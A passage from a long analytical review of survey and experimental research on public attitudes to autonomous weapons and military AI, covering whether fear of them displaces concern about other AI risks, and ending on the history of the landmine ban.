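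Even so, the average answer on the fully autonomous system was below the middle of the scale only in Britain. (The paper once gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) In 2018, by contrast, Ipsos found 61 per cent opposition. Opinion may have softened as drones became familiar from the war in Ukraine, but the two questions differ too much to show a trend. In the 2026 survey, the researchers described a "defence system" that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, and they acknowledge that an offensive weapon would probably have met more resistance.

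People also disagreed a good deal about the fully autonomous system. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, was 1.97 in the United States and 1.94 in Britain, close to the 2.0 that would result if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven answers. Although the average was near 4, many people found the system quite acceptable and many others found it unacceptable. Americans' answers about the satellite images varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.58.

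Comparisons between countries need more caution, since people in different places may use the same scale differently. The researchers tested for this and found that national averages on the combined six-use index were not directly comparable, so Taiwan's higher scores may partly reflect how people there answer questionnaires. This problem does not affect the ranking of uses within each country. The sample also leaves out people living with the weapons, such as Ukrainians, and several important developers of them, including Russia, Israel and Turkey.

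### What goes with support for military AI

The survey also measured respondents' wider beliefs. Jungherr and his co-authors used a regression, a statistical model that estimates how far each belief goes with support when the others stay the same. Leaving out age, gender, education and a very weak term for trust in the major powers, their result for the average of the six uses is roughly:

support ≈ country baseline + 0.45 × (AI's benefits) + 0.17 × (hawkishness) + 0.10 × (AI's risks) + 0.10 × (confidence in international rules) − 0.01 × (opposition on principle)

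Each belief is measured on a scale from 1 to 7. If two people are otherwise alike but one rates AI's benefits two points higher, the model predicts that person will rate military AI 0.9 points higher. A two-point difference in opposition on principle (the view that machines should not make life-and-death decisions) changes the prediction by only 0.02 points.

That figure covers all six uses, most of which don't involve machines deciding to kill. The researchers therefore ran the model again for the fully autonomous system alone, comparing people one standard deviation apart on each belief. Stronger opposition on principle was associated with 0.17 points less support, and stronger belief in AI's benefits with 0.74 points more. So even for killer robots, belief in AI's benefits was about four times as strong a predictor of support as moral opposition.

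The researchers conclude from this that everyday experience of AI may shape views of military AI more than fear of killer robots does. Their evidence does not quite support that, because the questions on benefits covered economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters and threats to humanity, not respondents' own use of chatbots or household devices. The result shows that people who expect AI to be good for society also tend to accept it in the armed forces, but it does not show where that expectation comes from.

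The survey's most surprising result was that people who saw more risk in AI supported military AI more, even when the system was fully autonomous. The researchers had predicted the opposite before they collected the data. They suggest that worried people may want their own side to be armed. They also suggest that some respondents regard AI as very powerful, and so rate both its dangers and its uses highly.

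Another explanation may be that some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. The statements about AI's risks and about international rules were all worded so that agreement gave a high score. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people who scored higher on either set tended to support military AI more. A habit of choosing high numbers would produce this pattern. It would also hide part of the true link between moral opposition and rejection of military AI, because agreeing with the moral opposition statements gave a high score too. The researchers excluded people who raced through the survey or gave the same answer down a whole grid, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

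People who were anxious about lost jobs, manipulated voters and threats to humanity were, if anything, slightly more favourable to military AI. A rise in general worry about AI would therefore not necessarily spill over and make people less willing to see armies use it. However, the answers all come from a single period, so they cannot show what would happen if worry increased.

Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. The national circumstances that did matter involved particular foreign powers. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive of military AI. A government that cites public opinion for or against these weapons is usually presenting one side of a disagreement among its own citizens.

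### Warfare among 71 AI scenarios

Researchers can only tell whether people fear AI weapons more than other AI risks by asking about both in the same survey. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) does this, adding the answers of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to the German public's ratings of 71 scenarios. The same research appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

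Each participant saw 15 of the 71 scenarios, chosen at random. Each scenario was a short statement about AI in ten years' time, for example that it "promotes innovation" or "determines warfare". Participants rated how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the six-point scales to run from −100 to +100, so a risk score of 66 corresponds to an average answer of about 5.2 out of 6.

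| In ten years, AI ... | Risk, public | Risk, experts | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 78 | 68 | 91 |
| supervises our private life | 67 | 65 | 56 | 61 |
| determines warfare | 66 | 72 | 24 | 40 |
| administers justice | 65 | 40 | −29 | −6 |
| makes political decisions | 63 | 55 | −17 | 4 |
| knows everything about me | 61 | 74 | 44 | 35 |
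| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 58 | 56 | 25 | 55 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57 | 44 | 18 | −24 |
| decides about our death | 51 | 24 | −33 | −38 |
| destroys many jobs | 49 | 46 | 46 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | 42 | 31 | −20 | −76 |

Warfare ranked third for risk among both the public and experts. The public scored it only two points below criminal misuse, which ranked first. About 230 members of the public rated each scenario, so each average could easily be off by several points, and the order of the top three is unreliable. The experts' averages are much less precise because only about 25 experts rated each scenario. Still, the experts scored warfare 53 points above their average for all 71 scenarios, a gap that is hard to explain by chance.

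The AI experts generally saw less risk than the public, with an average of 19 against 35, but warfare was one of only 17 scenarios out of 71 that they rated as riskier than the public did. In the old disagreement over nuclear power, by contrast, lay people ranked it as far riskier than experts did. The experts' ratings therefore give little support to the view that fear of AI in war is a layman's mistake, although these experts specialize in AI and may know no more about armies than anyone else.

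The public considered AI that determines warfare fairly useless, at −23, while the experts were neutral, at 1. Overall, the public judged only criminal misuse and AI deciding about people's deaths to be worse than warfare. The experts judged a dozen scenarios to be worse, including AI that divides society or favours certain groups of people. Both groups seem to have regarded military AI as dangerous, with the experts seeing more possible uses for it.

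There is no sign here of a special horror of warfare beyond its risks and lack of benefits. Brauner and his co-authors calculated how the public's overall judgment of a scenario depends on its ratings:

overall judgment ≈ 1.4 − 0.50 × risk + 0.71 × usefulness

For warfare, the formula predicts a score of about −48 from a risk of 66 and a usefulness of −23, and the public's actual score was −51. Criminal misuse scored −66, well below the predicted −52. If people had a moral revulsion against AI in war that went beyond its consequences, warfare should also score well below its prediction. But people who are revolted by something may also rate it as risky and useless, in which case the prediction already reflects their revulsion.

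Participants found it much harder to imagine an AI catastrophe. The public ranked the destruction of humanity 28th for risk, and the experts thought it very unlikely. The public worried more about the loss of human control, which ranked eighth, though less than about warfare. These figures could support the concern that dread of weapons draws attention away from catastrophic risk, since the public already seemed more worried about weapons. But hiring software scored about as high as loss of control, so ordinary harms of AI were not far below warfare either. The rankings also depend on how the list words each scenario. "Determines warfare" isn't limited to autonomous weapons and could mean anything from a drone that picks its own targets to a computer that plans a campaign.

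Experts' priorities vary with the method too. The specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* most often put weapons and cyberattacks first. But Karanam, of University College London, sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers into categories and found that most were about everyday problems in how people use AI, and few were about an apocalypse. Karanam also warns that "misuse" is often a catch-all, because researchers who mention it do not specify who would do what. A survey category called "misuse" could therefore lump together autonomous weapons, fraud and propaganda.

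### What worried Americans in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, fears that had seemed remote to the German participants were common in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll followed public warnings about AI agents escaping human control. The theory of availability predicts that such warnings make the fear easier to call to mind, but this can't be tested here because Quinnipiac published no earlier figure for the same question. Answers to a question it had asked before, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, had changed little since March. In September 53 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good.

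Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. An autonomous weapon fits both descriptions, since a commander sends it out and it then attacks by itself, so the answers don't show which danger people associate with it. They do suggest that more people are frightened by humans misusing AI than by AI acting on its own. Campaigners who emphasise the weapon's autonomy may therefore be stressing the less frightening part of their case.

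CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published in September, similarly found that most Americans worried about jobs and about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Later that month, an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults also found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

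AP-NORC's respondents also rated the government's priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Most gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth, about half to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Keeping weapons under human control was not among the priorities that AP-NORC reported. Some respondents who endorsed human control in general may have been thinking of weapons, and others of chatbots or self-driving lorries. A truck driver from Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to such vehicles.

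Governments often defend new weapons by pointing to a rival, so the low priority American voters gave to competition with China is relevant to military AI. They apparently found that argument less persuasive than the case for human control, at least for AI in general. It might persuade more of them if a pollster described a Chinese drone swarm.

### Objecting when asked

In the nine-country survey, the same people's answers varied considerably with the wording. Americans' average agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control was 6.05 out of 7, while their average agreement that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable was 5.15. Yet they rated the defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention at 4.31 for appropriateness, slightly on the favourable side. If they had applied the first principle strictly, the rating should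 have been close to 2.

The wording probably explains much of the difference. "Machines" and "life and death" bring a victim to mind, while "defence system" suggests protection and "enemy units" could mean empty vehicles. Respondents may also have thought that a commander who switches the system on remains in control, which is close to the American government's position. Jungherr and his co-authors cite earlier research in which part of the opposition to autonomous weapons depended on the results people expected from them, which experiments can test by changing the scenario. Campaigners and defence ministries can therefore both find majority support, often from the same people.

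People can also rate a risk as serious without having it in mind. Salience, or how readily people think of an issue unprompted, matters more to politicians because people who do so are more likely to act on it. Researchers can measure salience by asking people to name their main worries about AI before showing them a list, or by making them choose among risks. Neither the campaign's polls nor the nine-country survey used either method for autonomous weapons. The German ratings come closer because they allow comparison, but participants rated one scenario at a time and could call all of them dangerous.

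Military AI seems to be unfamiliar to a quarter or more of the public in France and Britain, judging by how many people declined to rate it, even though almost everyone has a view on whether machines should ever decide about life and death without human control. Of 1,000 respondents in France, 904 gave an opinion on that question, but only 674 rated the autonomous defence system. In Britain the figures were 934 and 767. Squeamishness about killing cannot explain the difference, because nearly as many people declined to rate the analysis of satellite images, which 734 French and 782 British respondents rated.

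The American polls also suggest, though only weakly, that autonomous weapons are not prominent in people's minds. Pollsters choose questions partly according to what is in the news, so the absence of weapons from their main findings reflects news coverage as well as voters' concerns. Better evidence would come from a poll that asked the same people every year to say in their own words what they feared most about AI, and recorded how many mentioned war. Until someone runs such a poll, surveys support the claim that people object to autonomous weapons and consider AI in war very risky, but not the stronger claim that these weapons dominate their fears about AI.

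## Experiments: what changes opinion, and whether one fear displaces another

The nine-country survey showed how much answers about autonomous weapons depend on the wording. Political scientists have run experiments that randomly assign people to different wordings, to test how firm opposition to autonomous weapons is and whether alarm about one AI risk lowers concern about others.

### How firm the opposition is

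The American political scientist Michael Horowitz published an early experiment on autonomous weapons in 2016. Some respondents answered a plain question about the weapons, similar to the one Charli Carpenter had asked in 2013. Others first read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were not. On the plain question, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure. Support rose significantly when the text made the weapons seem more necessary. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz argues that opinion is still malleable, partly because most people know little about the weapons. He used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), but their answers to the plain question were fairly close to those in Carpenter's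 poll.

The result bears on the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, but Horowitz thought it was too early to conclude this. Carpenter replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, that he had not measured conscience at all. She argued that leading questions can push answers almost anywhere, and that he had tested only the advantages of the weapons, never a malfunction or a massacre of civilians. She compared his method with polls that ask about torture in a "ticking time bomb" scenario. Some respondents accepted torture when the question assumed that it works, but most Americans still opposed it. Carpenter sees conscience as what holds people back after they have heard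 the practical arguments.

Carpenter also pointed out that half of Horowitz's respondents were still strongly opposed after reading the favourable texts, though her figure may describe only some of the groups. If it is comparable with the 48 per cent on the plain question, the new support came mostly from people who had been unsure, and few opponents changed their minds. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, instead read the same experiment as evidence that opposition weakens substantially when the weapons are more useful than the alternatives.

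Horowitz answered that a plain question also steers people. Someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, so a plain poll mixes views about autonomy with views about weapons. Carpenter had already found majority opposition, and Horowitz expected texts in which the weapons performed worse only to increase it, so he left them out. A legislature considering a ban would hear arguments from both sides, so neither a plain poll nor a set of favourable texts quite matches the conditions that public opposition would have to withstand.

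Governments most often argue that a rival will build the weapons anyway, and this argument seems to work. Horowitz said that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News. A 2025 Gallup poll found a similar effect. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was already working on them.

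### Errors, responsibility and dignity

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested three common objections to autonomous weapons: that they make too many mistakes, that nobody is accountable for what they do, and that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. In June 2022 they recruited 999 American adults through the paid research platform Prolific. Participants read about a United Nations force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The commander learns of a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with either of two drones. A remote pilot chooses the target for one, and a computer program chooses it for the other without further human input. Participants had to say which drone they preferred.

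The researchers varied what people read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds are the share of people choosing the autonomous drone divided by the share choosing the piloted one, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, as described to participants | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
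|---|---|---|
| No information | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 (within chance) | about 66% |

The researchers reported the 7 per cent directly. The other shares in the table are approximations calculated from their odds ratios. For example, a share of 7 per cent means odds of 0.07 divided by 0.93, or about 0.075. An odds ratio of 2.0 doubles the odds to 0.15, which corresponds to a share of 13 per cent.

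Most people preferred the human pilot when the autonomous drone was no safer, but most chose the drone once it was even modestly safer. Making it much safer had little further effect, and about a third still preferred the pilot. This suggests that most of the resistance came from fear of accidents, while a minority objected to the drone whatever its safety record.

In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one about 37 per cent. People who thought the autonomous drone was more accurate were more likely to choose it. Those who thought the two were equally accurate still tended to prefer the piloted one, so perceived accuracy does not fully explain the aversion. When participants in the main experiment explained their choice in their own words, many doubted that a program could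 tell civilians from fighters, and some said that a human should do any killing.

Respondents' guesses about accuracy may be right. The figures in the story came from previous operations, but no army has published comparable data on real autonomous drones. If a government claimed its drones were more accurate than pilots, people would ask how it had counted the dead, and voters might not believe the answer. The experiment shows how people react to a safety record they accept, which is probably the most favourable case for the weapons.

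Accountability had much less effect, although campaigners in Geneva put it at the centre of their case. Participants who read that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than those who read the same text without that promise. Few participants mentioned responsibility in their own explanations. Yet in another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone. People apparently recognised the problem when a researcher raised it, as many of the opponents in the Ipsos poll did, but it had little influence on which drone they chose. One sentence about accountable officers may also have been too weak to reassure anyone who doubted that the officers would be punished.

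The evidence on dignity is correlational, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to care about it. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants rated their agreement that even terrorists should be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and gave their view of an imaginary machine that executes prisoners on its own. People who showed more concern for dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many of them set that concern aside when the piloted drone was even modestly more likely to hit civilians. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a program and being killed by a human, though 41 per cent thought that killing by a program was less ethical.

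Horowitz found 38 per cent in favour of autonomous weapons when he asked a plain question, but only 7 per cent of participants in the Prolific experiment chose an autonomous drone over a piloted one when they knew nothing about the error rates. Many people who say they support autonomous weapons may simply want their armed forces to have effective weapons, and would prefer a person in control if they could have one. Differences in the samples and scenarios may also explain part of the gap. A treaty that required human control but allowed drones would fit these preferences better than a ban on a whole class of weapon.

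### Beyond American respondents and terrorist targets

These experiments shared a weakness because they surveyed Americans, often about strikes on terrorists. People might tolerate methods against terrorists that they would reject against an ordinary army. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka therefore joined Anja Dahlmann in a larger comparison, *Mind over Metal*, with respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered the experiment, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and varied the targeting risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

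*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary by Peace Research Center Prague, where part of the research team works, reports that the enemy's identity had no significant effect and that information about risk influenced people similarly in all four countries. The first finding weakens the suspicion that American experiments exaggerate support by choosing unsympathetic targets. The second makes public opposition a less secure basis for a treaty, since a reassuring safety record appears to win people over in countries with very different politics. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries, but, as with the nine-country survey, people in different countries may use the same answer scale differently.

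### Moral objections that evidence can change

Carpenter treats the public's moral objections as firm and its practical objections as soft. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, instead distinguish people by whether they hold their view as a moral conviction and by whether they are concerned with the nature of the weapon or the results of using it. This gives four kinds of reasoning.

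One person might have a moral conviction that a machine must never kill, and a lower error rate would not answer that objection. Another may feel just as strongly that killing civilians is wrong, and object to autonomous weapons because they expect civilians to die. If the weapons turn out to protect civilians, the same principle would count in favour of the weapons. People without moral convictions on the subject might dislike handing control to a computer, or doubt that the weapons are worth the money.

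Horowitz and Maxey tested the framework with two national surveys of Americans. They found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. This helps explain why Carpenter found moral language in her respondents' answers while Horowitz found that practical information changed people's minds. It also means that a pollster who counts moral objections will overestimate how many people would still object to a more accurate weapon.

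Some weapons seem to carry a stigma that their consequences cannot explain. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment in which 1,046 American adults judged imaginary military strikes. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success so that they could estimate the effect of each separately. Expected deaths mattered most. But even when deaths and effectiveness were equal, respondents favoured cyberattacks most, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike that would kill more people or was less likely to succeed if it used a weapon they found more acceptable.

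Allison and colleagues did not include autonomous weapons in their ranking. If they had, the result would have been good evidence on whether people object to the weapons themselves or to their expected effects. The reputations of chemical and nuclear weapons rest on visible victims and decades of law and argument, which autonomous weapons do not yet have. The third of participants who kept preferring a pilot, even when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians, may be showing the beginning of a similar stigma, or they may not have believed the figures.

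### The "killer robots" label and science fiction

Critics of the campaign against autonomous weapons often blame the public's fear on films and on the phrase "killer robots". Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this in a study published in 2018, which they summarise on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about the science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the questions about films first, which would bring murderous machines to mind, and half afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the weapons question used the phrase "killer robots".

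The phrase did not significantly affect opposition, and neither did the order of the questions in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, but thinking about the films just beforehand increased opposition only among the most devoted viewers. The experiment did not assign people to watch films, so keen viewers may differ from others in ways that also affect their view of weapons. When respondents gave their reasons in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

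Films do not appear to be the reason for most opposition, though they may give some viewers examples of a danger they have never seen, as the theory of availability suggests. Young and Carpenter measured what people think when a pollster asks them. A memorable label might do more to get the subject into a newspaper or a minister's speech, which their experiment did not examine.

### Testing whether fear of catastrophe distracts

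After AI researchers and company heads signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction in May 2023, critics argued that talk of doomsday drew attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked images. This claim, called the distraction hypothesis, parallels the claim that dread of killer robots crowds out concern about other AI risks, but researchers have tested it more thoroughly.

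*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, argues that for one version of the hypothesis that one fear displaces another to be true, talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment in AI, and that hype would have to draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation for the hype is that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Two concerns can therefore rise one after the other, or one can rise while the other falls, without either causing the change. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly deciding who sees the warnings.

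*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 Prolific participants in total. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three. Each treatment group read five headlines with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

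As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the headlines affected the same people's views of immediate harms, which tests whether fear of catastrophe distracts from those harms. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. Without the correction, 69 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect.

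| Judgment about AI's immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them | 1 (3,000 people, US) | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI is capable of causing them | 3 (4,800 people, US) | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI is capable of causing them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely within ten years | 2 (3,000 people, US and UK) | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
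| They are likely within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact would be significant | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact would be significant | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects is negative. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points out of 10, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check this result, and it did not replicate. Judging from the published p-value, the third study's margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, so its result is compatible with a drop of up to 0.2 points but not with one as large as in the second study.

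The other six effects are positive, and one is clearly larger than chance would produce. In the first study, catastrophe headlines raised belief in AI's ability to cause immediate harms by about two-thirds as much as they raised belief in its ability to cause a catastrophe. This suggests spillover, but the evidence is fragile because the third study found a smaller effect that did not survive the correction. The researchers also came to suspect that the first study's question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they later asked about the two separately.

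Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That qualifier is justified because participants rated each risk separately and could rate all of them highly, while the theory of limited attention concerns situations in which people have to leave something out. They also answered soon after reading five headlines, whereas the distraction hypothesis is usually about months of news coverage.

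### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

An analysis from late 2023 looked for distraction in what people and institutions did. The author, who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the side that worries about catastrophe, compared the months before and after existential risk became prominent in the spring of that year. Google searches provided the most systematic evidence. In effect, the author estimated this model for each topic:

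interest in topic = constant + *b* × (interest in existential risk) + *c* × (interest in AI) + everything else

Interest is a topic's search volume, measured in standard deviations from its average. A negative *b* would mean that searches for existential risk displaced searches for the topic. For lethal autonomous weapons, *b* was +0.1 (95 per cent interval −0.16 to +0.30), so the data are compatible with a small effect in either direction or none. For algorithmic bias it was +0.2, also not distinguishable from zero. For AI and copyright it was −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10), the clearest case of possible displacement.

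These estimates are weak evidence, as the author acknowledged. The model assumes that nothing else influences both kinds of search, but a single news story about an AI company could easily do so. It also assumes that the influence runs in only one direction. The raw figures for autonomous weapons differ from the model's estimate. Searches for these weapons fell by half a standard deviation between the months after ChatGPT's release and the months after existential risk gained attention, while searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose. The war in Ukraine or the usual decline of interest in a news story may explain the fall.

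The model estimates whether existential risk distracts from autonomous weapons. It doesn't test whether interest in weapons takes interest away from anything else, so even a reliable estimate wouldn't answer the question about dread of weapons.

The author also found that prominent critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of concern about extinction. Their funding did not fall either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Grants take months to arrange, though, and the boom in AI may have increased money for every side of the debate. Nobody can observe how much the critics would have received without the warnings about extinction.

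Two events in the autumn of 2023 come closer to measuring governments' attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that catastrophe had pushed other risks off the agenda. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November concentrated on catastrophe. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with related subjects, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. The agenda would look the same whether this was the real reason, and the summit reflected a division of labour, or an excuse for letting catastrophe crowd out present harms.

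### What makes people more concerned

Abstract warnings may fail to displace other worries because they do not affect people strongly. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, researchers wrote short stories about four AI risks: biased face recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

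Every story raised concern, and the stories about a single victim raised it significantly more. Participants also found those stories more vivid, and in a statistical analysis this vividness explained their greater effect. The researchers randomised the victim but not the vividness, so another quality of the stories, such as how sad they were, might explain some of the difference. The most compelling story described a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Unlike the others, it was set in the future and did not come from a news report.

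That result suggests that a weapon can provoke strong concern before it has harmed anyone, if a writer imagines a victim. Campaigners against autonomous weapons can do this easily, since one drone hunting one person makes a complete story. Extinction is harder to tell as a story because it would have billions of victims and there is no example to describe.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, unlike the rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's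 experiments. A message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

Messages about jobs moved people most, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about inequality and mental health did less well, and those about existential risk came last. The researchers found that people rarely connected their own worries about work with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Job messages might therefore produce less political pressure than their score suggests.

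The message test is a limited guide to dread of autonomous weapons. No message dealt with a machine that chooses its own targets, which is a different subject from weapons of mass destruction. The scores are also relative, so existential risk could come last and still move some people to act. The test dates from October 2025, and by September 2026 a large share of Americans told pollsters they worried about AI and human survival. Two authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI and has an interest in finding messages that work, though it had no obvious reason to prefer messages about jobs to messages about extinction.

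The researchers also interviewed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. When asked to rank public problems, people put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Many voters worry about war separately from AI, so autonomous weapons might gain attention as part of that worry without making anyone think about AI. Among "World Guardians", the researchers' name for one of the groups most inclined to take civic action, 57 per cent worried about AI making decisions in warfare and 49 per cent about AI replacing human relationships.

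### The missing test with autonomous weapons

No published experiment appears to have used autonomous weapons as the distracting risk. Hoes and Gilardi's result is the nearest substitute, but there are reasons to expect a different outcome with weapons. A drone attack is easier to picture than extinction, so it might take up more of a reader's attention. However, people may think of it as a matter of war rather than technology, in which case it would draw attention from other wars and leave concern about hiring software or chatbots unchanged.

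Researchers could settle much of this with a modest extension of the existing design. They could have one group read about an autonomous drone that kills civilians, another about a piloted drone that kills the same number, and a third about something unrelated. Comparing the two drone stories would separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of war. Participants would divide a fixed budget among several AI risks, including loss of control over advanced AI. If the autonomous drone story lowered the amounts for the other risks, attention to weapons would be drawing support away from them. If it raised the amount for loss of control, fear of autonomous weapons would be spreading to advanced AI.

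Even this would measure only individuals' concern. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Public concern could remain equally high for every risk while most of the hearings went to one of them.

Some evidence suggests that public opinion influences the people who set agendas. Allison and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which seeing opinion data changed senior politicians' views on international issues, and a 2021 study in which public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force. Researchers can also run experiments on legislators. One team gave members of the British Parliament scenarios to test whether a nuclear threat is more credible when a machine controls the launch, and found that in some circumstances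 it is. Researchers could similarly show legislators or their staff a story about an autonomous weapon and then ask them to divide ten days of hearings among AI risks.

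## Landmines and other weapons that public horror helped to ban

Governments take years to ban a weapon, far longer than any experiment lasts, so earlier bans are the best evidence on whether public horror can last that long and lead to a binding rule. Campaigners against autonomous weapons modeled their effort mainly on the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, partly because some of them had worked on that treaty.

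### From military tool to humanitarian harm

Critics called landmines barbarous and cowardly when armies began to lay them in the nineteenth century. The objections faded, and soldiers came to see mines as a cheap, ordinary way to protect a position or slow an attacker. A 1980 protocol to the CCW placed weak restrictions on their use, and few people outside the armed forces noticed.

The people who treated the wounded and cleared the mines began to change this. Red Cross surgeons kept records of mine injuries in field hospitals. In the typical injury they described, a buried mine takes off the foot or lower leg and drives soil and bone up into what remains, so the surgeon has to amputate higher and often operate again. In 1991 the human rights groups Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights reported that about one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb. Deminers, including those of the Mines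 Advisory Group (MAG), a British charity, could add that mines stay active for decades and keep families off their fields long after a war. In 1992 six organisations, several of them with such field experience, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which grew to more than 1,000 groups.

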